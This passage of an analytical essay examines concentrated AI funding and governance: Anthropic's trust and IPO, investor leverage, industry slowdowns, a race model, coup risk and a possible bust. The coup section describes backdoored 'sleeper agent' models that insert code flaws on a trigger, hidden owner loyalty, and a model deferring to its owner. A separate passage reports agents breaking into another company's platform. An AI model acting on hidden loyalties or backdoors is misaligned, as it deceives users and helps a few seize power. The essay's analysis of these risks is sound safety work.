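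The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the votes of their special share follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

The trust chooses who supervises management but doesn't make management's decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily operations. They can replace directors who ignore them, but they can't order the company to cancel a model.

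The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, calculated that they held three of six seats after a director resigned the next month. He also thought the trustees at the time had little background in keeping AI under human control, although one trustee, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, had endorsed a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A Harvard physicist has since joined the trust, but Mowshowitz still considers it a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

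Fried thinks Anthropic's trust is better designed than OpenAI's nonprofit because a large enough majority of investors can abolish it, so trustees will hesitate to do anything extreme. People who care about safety may see that power as a weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that nobody outside the company knew how large the majority had to be, and that a few investors such as Amazon and Google might control a large fraction of the shares.

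The stock-market listing seems to have moved this power away from investors. Outside shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so if the required majority is counted from those votes, they can't reach it without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. Fried gave his opinion in June, months before Anthropic published these details. His argument may still hold if the trustees fear the founders, but then the trust is a weak check on the founders.

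### What a listing changes

A listed company has to publish its accounts and describe its risks, but it doesn't have to give investors control. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

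Investors often accept share structures that give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable shares in their first three years. The most promising companies can demand the most from investors, so the higher returns aren't evidence that extra votes make founders better managers.

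Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that must balance their interests against a public purpose. Any such discount was hard to see when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, before falling back to around $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors had also bought SpaceX's shares when it went public in June, despite Elon Musk's voting control.

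*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed its own listing, probably until 2027. Until then, OpenAI depends on private backers who can still set conditions. Amazon has already set some, and Siegler mentions a report that they may include OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement because the nonprofit's control made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

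Once a company is publicly listed, a shareholder who disapproves of what it does can sell, but the company keeps the money it raised. A lower share price still matters if the company pays its staff partly in shares or expects to sell more. This gives the company a reason to do what most investors want, and they may not favor caution.

### Does investing buy influence over safety?

Some investors hope to make a laboratory safer by owning part of it. Without enough votes, they must persuade its leaders or threaten to keep back the next round of funding. Let *L* be what the company would lose by going without the money and *K* be the cost of the change the investors want. As before, let *f* be the chance that the company would find the money elsewhere. A company that cares only about its finances gives in if

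*K* < (1 − *f*)*L*.

Suppose going without the money would cost the company $10 billion and the safety measure would cost it $2 billion. The threat works if *f* is 50%, because the company expects to lose $5 billion by refusing, but fails if *f* is 90%, because the expected loss is then only $1 billion.

Jaan Tallinn defends his stake in Anthropic partly by saying that others would have funded the company anyway. If he is right, investors like him couldn't get much by threatening to withhold money. Elon Musk withheld money from OpenAI in 2017, when far fewer people wanted to fund it, and still didn't get control.

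Safety-minded backers have had little visible influence over the companies they funded. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, although Tallinn held a stake in the company. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX received non-voting shares in it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). There is no public sign that investors who backed the company out of concern about AI tried to prevent this.

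Open Philanthropy has the best claim of any backer to have influenced a major decision. Its 2017 grant put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year he left, and voted to dismiss Altman two years later. The connection is indirect, since Toner made her own decision and needed three others to agree. Staff and Microsoft forced the board to reverse the dismissal within days.

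There seems to be no documented case of a safety-minded investor stopping a training run or delaying a release. Investors usually give advice in private, so they may have had influence that outsiders can't see. Influence would also be hard to recognize at a company like Anthropic, whose founders already shared many of these investors' worries and might have made the same choices anyway.

### Paying for safety research

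Donors can also pay people outside the companies to study the dangers of AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn have supplied much of this money, and in 2022 Bankman-Fried looked likely to become a third large source. That February, his Future Fund said it hoped to give away at least $100 million within the year, for AI safety and other causes. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

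The collapse also hurt researchers who had already received FTX money. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, decided to return $1.25 million. The people winding up FTX sought records of $6.5 million given to another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. A field with dozens of large donors could have absorbed the loss of one much more easily.

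Having few donors can also limit which questions researchers study. Suppose an unusual idea has a 20% chance of appealing to any one donor. With five donors who judge independently, the chance that at least one will fund it rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here the result is mostly welcome because a bad research grant rarely does much harm.

In 2024, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, showed how much one couple's choices can matter when their foundation stopped funding several smaller fields. One was the study of digital minds, which covers whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. But private donors don't decide the whole agenda, because AI companies employ many safety researchers and the British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for what became its AI Security Institute.

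Much larger sums may come from the AI companies' own shares. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and AI safety (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). If 2% of that went to safety, it would be $500 million, several times what donors connected with effective altruism gave in either 2021 or 2022. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Safety researchers funded this way would depend on the value of the companies they study, and might hesitate to recommend that those companies stop.

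Research funding has at least produced work that laboratories use. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, and its testing team later became METR. There is no public evidence that the tests delayed the release. Still, donors helped outsiders get access to an unreleased frontier model, and most safety-minded investors can't point to a comparable result from their stakes.

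### Could the companies slow down together?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will carry out its other ideas for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does.

Suppose four companies would each gain 10 units if all slowed down, but any company that slowed down while a rival didn't would lose 6. If continuing at full speed is worth zero, a company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all three rivals will join is above 6/16, or 37.5%. If each rival is independently 70% likely to join, that chance is 34% and the company keeps going, but at 75% each it is 42% and the company slows down. A modest increase in trust can change everyone's decision. But if a company would gain more than 10 by racing ahead while the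 others held back, trust would not be enough, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

These leaders have little trust in each other. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that each thinks he is the one who can be trusted with advanced AI, and races because he fears the others. This fits how OpenAI and Anthropic began, but it understates commercial motives.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals agreeing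 to develop AI more slowly than they would if they were competing, arguing that subscribers would get less for their money.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

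The plaintiffs have a useful precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe, and held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is dangerous. But the plaintiffs also have to prove an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay in public may not count as one, and it would be hard to show what subscribers lost if no company slowed down.

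Even a weak lawsuit can discourage the private talks that might build trust between rivals. The government seems unlikely to remove that risk soon. Donald Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation, and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Eleven days after the suit, Amodei, Musk and other executives signed the White House commitment on internal controls and audits, which does not require anyone to slow down.

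## What risk scenarios follow when few people hold both the conviction and the money?

When a few people hold both the conviction and the money, at least four things could go wrong. A backer could multiply spending faster than safety research can keep up. Rivals could cut precautions to stay ahead, a small group could use advanced AI to take power, or the whole investment could collapse. Some remedies for one risk would worsen another. Merging the developers, for example, would ease a race between them but concentrate power further.

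### A sudden surge

A surge could start if someone who already controls vast resources became convinced that superintelligence was near and worth spending almost anything to get. New data centers take years to build, which is one reason Andy Jones's 2020 forecast of a sudden jump failed. But a government or a large cloud company could divert existing computers from other work. The five best-equipped frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so there is a lot to divert.

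If the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI compute and a government raises that share to 20%, the next model could use ten times as much compute without anyone making a new chip. Training compute has recently grown five times a year, so this jump would equal about 17 months of growth. Engineers would still have to make chips in many buildings work together, so the real jump would probably be smaller.

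Money speeds up safety research less easily than it speeds up model development. Evaluators can't test a model until it exists, and experienced researchers are scarce at any salary. If a developer tripled its spending on models each year but raised its safety spending by 50% a year, then after three years it would spend an eighth as much on safety per dollar of model spending as it did at the start. That ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a good test can work on many models.

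Governments have made such jumps before, most famously for the atomic bomb. Some AI developers already worry about keeping up at the present pace. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, partly to let research on controlling AI catch up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). By then its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so extra compute could also speed up research.

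Lawmakers may be further behind than researchers. In an essay that month, Amodei worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a rule that arrives a year late fits models trained with a fifth of the compute used for current ones.

A surge could also make the world safer. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, point out that faster American development could widen the US lead over China and so reduce the pressure to race. A developer 17 months ahead could spend a year on testing and still finish first. But China might speed up in response, and the leader might not use the extra time for testing. When the Americans learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose was gone, but nearly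 everyone else kept working on it.

Outsiders might detect a secret surge by noticing what has disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the two countries were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so a lack of publications would be weaker evidence today. A better sign would be ordinary cloud customers suddenly losing access to chips, or a government ordering companies to reserve them.

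### A race between developers

A race can be dangerous even if every developer would rather be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

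A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so it rarely changes the winner when μ is large.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

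*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

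The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. They can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is rarely weak enough to gamble. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

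Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk more than removing competitors. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, going from five teams to three lowers the risk from 60% to 33%, but keeping all five and halving the enmity lowers it to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust through joint projects and shared discoveries, but the founders of today's laboratories have mostly started rival laboratories instead.

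Funding concentration reduces the number of teams but doesn't necessarily make a race safer. If two rich companies buy the same chips, hire from the same small group of researchers and end up almost equally capable, μ is small and the winner depends on how many precautions each takes. With two teams at μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is between 75% and 83%, depending on what the teams know, which is higher than with five teams at μ = 2. The closest real example is probably OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models roughly tie on benchmarks. A single company that could far outspend everyone would have less reason to hurry, but the model doesn't cover that case because all its teams draw their capabilities from the same range.

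People inside the companies describe pressure much like that in the model. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. According to Axios, the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. They know the industry well, but this belief is also convenient for them because it excuses them from stopping.

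OpenAI did pause training alone for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reports. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by only about 6% in two weeks, so the pause set OpenAI back little, and it came after the accident. Still, the pause is a real objection to the model, which assumes that safety always slows a team down. A company whose agents attack other businesses may lose customers, get sued or face new laws, so precautions can help it compete.

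Others suspect the leaders' motives for wanting to slow everyone down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei said so. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it is not a good reason to dismiss the danger.

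Any agreement would also need inspections. According to Lawfare, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. In the model, companies that learn how close their rivals are may race harder, which is a reason for inspectors to limit what they reveal. They could confirm that every company was staying under a compute limit without publishing how capable its AI systems were.

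People who doubt that an American slowdown would work usually point to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they learn from would be less capable. That is plausible while Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, but the effect would be weaker if they took the lead.

The early sign of a dangerous race is a company making its safety promises depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to delay even if its rivals did not. It would be worse if companies also began spending less time testing models before release, because they would then be trading safety for speed in practice as well as in policy.

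### A small group takes power

Seizing a country has always required many willing people. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry about coups by heads of state and military officers as well as by the people who run AI companies.

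Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that none of them does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people have to know, the chance is about 82%. These numbers are only illustrative because real conspirators influence each other, but replacing staff with obedient machines could make it much less likely that anyone raises the alarm.

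Of the three risk factors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify, the most visible is AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders instead of to its rules. A president could use such systems to replace reluctant officials, or a general could use them to replace troops. Nobody has done this on a large scale. But in July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI explained that the model was trying to match its maker's opinion when asked for its own, and changed the model's instructions. The episode did little harm, but it suggests that a model can defer to its owner without anyone planning it.

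Secret loyalty would be harder to detect. A few people at a company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and that model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped build. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A hidden loyalty that could guide a model through a long political plot would be much more complicated, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

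The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or weapons design. Companies already have a version of this. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A less scrupulous owner could have kept this secret. Competitors usually catch up within months, which limits the danger at today's pace of progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project's chance of deciding what happens to everyone else depends on how fast, large and concentrated the progress is. A six-month lead matters far more if AI researchers can fit several years of progress into it.

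The leaders of the two companies best placed to gain this kind of power both say they are uneasy about it. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei saying he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating, "almost overnight, almost by accident". In August 2026 Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might control AI while everyone else lost their say. He added that people frightened of losing control of AI might give up "a lot of liberty for safety" and so help bring this about. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes this as a veiled reference to Amodei.

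Altman's argument is sound, but he doesn't apply it very strictly to himself. OpenAI is one of the handful of companies he was describing, and it keeps its most powerful models closed. He also doesn't oppose all government oversight. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that, three weeks after making this argument, Altman named the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI as the two biggest risks and welcomed a federal safety framework.

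The usual reply is that a few developers are easier to regulate than hundreds. Inspectors could visit every large training site, and a court could order a dangerous model shut down, which nobody can do once thousands of people have copies. Amodei adds that AI's need for compute concentrates power anyway, and that releasing a model's weights shifts power toward whoever owns the most chips. *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his comparison with courts, which he says can be rigid but protect weak people far better than vigilantes do.

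David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". He expects that requiring an agency to approve models would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The exchange began when the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker was repeating what others had told him, and Anthropic called the claim nonsense, so it is poor evidence of anyone's intentions.

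Regulation protects the public from a company, but not from the regulator. If a head of state tries to take power, having a single supervised laboratory means they only need to give orders to one organization. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, fears that a few private companies will decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough money to compete. Frontier models cost so much that such a commons would itself need a very rich backer, most likely a government.

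The hardest part of this scenario to believe is that a company could overpower a state. Governments have armies and can arrest executives or cut off a data center's electricity. A takeover would therefore more likely come from within a government or with its help. The plotters would also need AI that reliably did what they wanted, and laboratories are still struggling to build that. Several changes would be worrying long before any coup:

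- a company keeps its best model to itself for much longer than it used to;
- senior people can use that model without anyone recording what they ask it to do;
- an army buys AI that follows its commanders' orders without checking that they are legal.

### A failed bet

Investors can lose enormous sums on a technology that works. American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their industry to competition. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing about 12.5-fold a year. People at the network company WorldCom helped spread this claim. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that traffic was only doubling about once a year. After three years, a company that planned for the faster rate would have had nearly 250 times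 the capacity it needed.

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq fell 78%. WorldCom, whose managers had used fraud to hide the trouble, went bankrupt in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of assets on its books. That month Michael Powell, head of the Federal Communications Commission, told senators that the telecommunications industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value.

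The AI boom is larger. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 alone, $777 billion, is not far below what the telecommunications companies spent in those five years, even after adjusting for inflation. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on AI and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. The second figure is probably the share of wealth that Americans hold in stocks of every kind. If so, AI shares make up about 13% of their wealth, and a fall like the Nasdaq's would wipe out about a tenth of it.

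People who own no shares would lose too. The hyperscalers' capital spending is more than 2% of American GDP, so halving it would remove more than 1% of the economy's demand, although some of that money goes to foreign chip makers. Builders would lose work, and households might keep paying for power plants that utilities had built for canceled data centers.

A struggling company may also cut work that doesn't bring in revenue. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its AI ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI and was investing billions in OpenAI at the time. This was one company's decision during an AI boom, but it shows that safety staff can lose their jobs even while spending on AI rises.

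Safety donors would also be poorer, since much of their wealth is in AI shares. If Anthropic's value fell 78%, the $70 billion stake in its Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $15 billion. That would still be far more than donors gave to AI safety in 2021 and 2022. The money would probably hold up better in a crash than the researchers' jobs, if those running the fund were willing to sell shares at the lowest prices.

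A crash could let one confident backer or government buy data centers cheaply and begin a surge in AI development. Some people would still welcome a crash because laboratories would train fewer giant models for a few years, giving safety researchers and lawmakers time to catch up. After the telecommunications bust, though, the cables stayed in the ground, and later companies used them cheaply to build streaming video and cloud computing. AI chips age much faster than cables. At the recent rate of improvement, the same money buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years. But a buyer who moved quickly could still get a bargain. If bankrupt owners sold data centers at a fifth of their cost, $10 billion would buy what had cost $50 billion.

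Demand for AI is real, as Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue shows, but growing demand doesn't rule out a bust. Demand for the internet grew quickly throughout the telecommunications bust, which ruined companies that had borrowed against even faster growth. AI companies face a similar risk because they have promised payments that their present income can't cover.

AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but the largest companies kept their spending plans, so the bet on AI had not yet failed. More serious signs of trouble would be laboratories asking to delay lease payments, lenders refusing to refinance data centers, or suppliers having to pay out on their guarantees.

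### More developers or fewer?

The table shows how four possible remedies might affect each danger.

| Remedy | Surge | Race | Taking power | Failed bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge developers into one project | Worse, since one decision can redirect everything | Better at home, uncertain abroad | Worse | Worse, since all the money follows one plan |
| Encourage more developers | Better, since no one controls all the chips | Usually worse | Better | Mixed: smaller failures, but more of them |
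| Publish what each model can do | Better, since outsiders notice sooner | Worse in the model | Better | Better, since investors can check claims |
| Cap the compute used in training | Better | Better if the cap covers every rival | Mixed, since it may protect today's leaders | Could trigger one |

A cap on AI development could cause a market crash because share prices already assume rapid growth, so a government that wanted to prevent a dangerous race might hesitate to impose one. Similarly, better control of AI prevents accidents but also gives a would-be dictator the obedient machines needed for a coup.

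How many developers would be best depends on how tight the race is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of somebody taking power is 30% with one developer, 10% with two and 5% with five. A lone developer has nobody to race. For the others, the race model gives the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. The total chance that something goes wrong is then:

| Developers | Tight, hostile race (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | Loose, friendlier race (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5) |
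|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 13% |
| 5 | 68% | 6% |

One project is safest in the tight race, and five are safest in the loose one. People who disagree about how many developers there should be may therefore be disagreeing about how fierce the competition is or how much to trust whoever would run a single project.

In a paper published by the research organization Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that combining the West's AGI projects would be bad because it would concentrate power. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but pooling their chips might speed up its work and so push China to hurry. They aren't sure it would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it might also provoke larger attacks sooner. Both also study AI-enabled coups, so their concern about power doesn't independently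 support the coup report.

Some proposals try to combine the benefits of centralized and competitive development. A single closely supervised organization could only train the largest models, while many companies adapted and sold them. That would prevent a domestic race to train ever larger models without giving one company all the customers. It would work only if somebody could stop the organization from using its models for other purposes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors a project run by several countries, which would make it harder for any one leader to take control. The drawbacks it lists include slow, bureaucratic decisions and, again, too much power in one place.

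Hadshar and Davidson recommend improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of campaigning for a single project. Independent checks for hidden loyalties, for instance, would be useful whether there is one developer or ten, and so would records of what executives ask their most powerful models to do.
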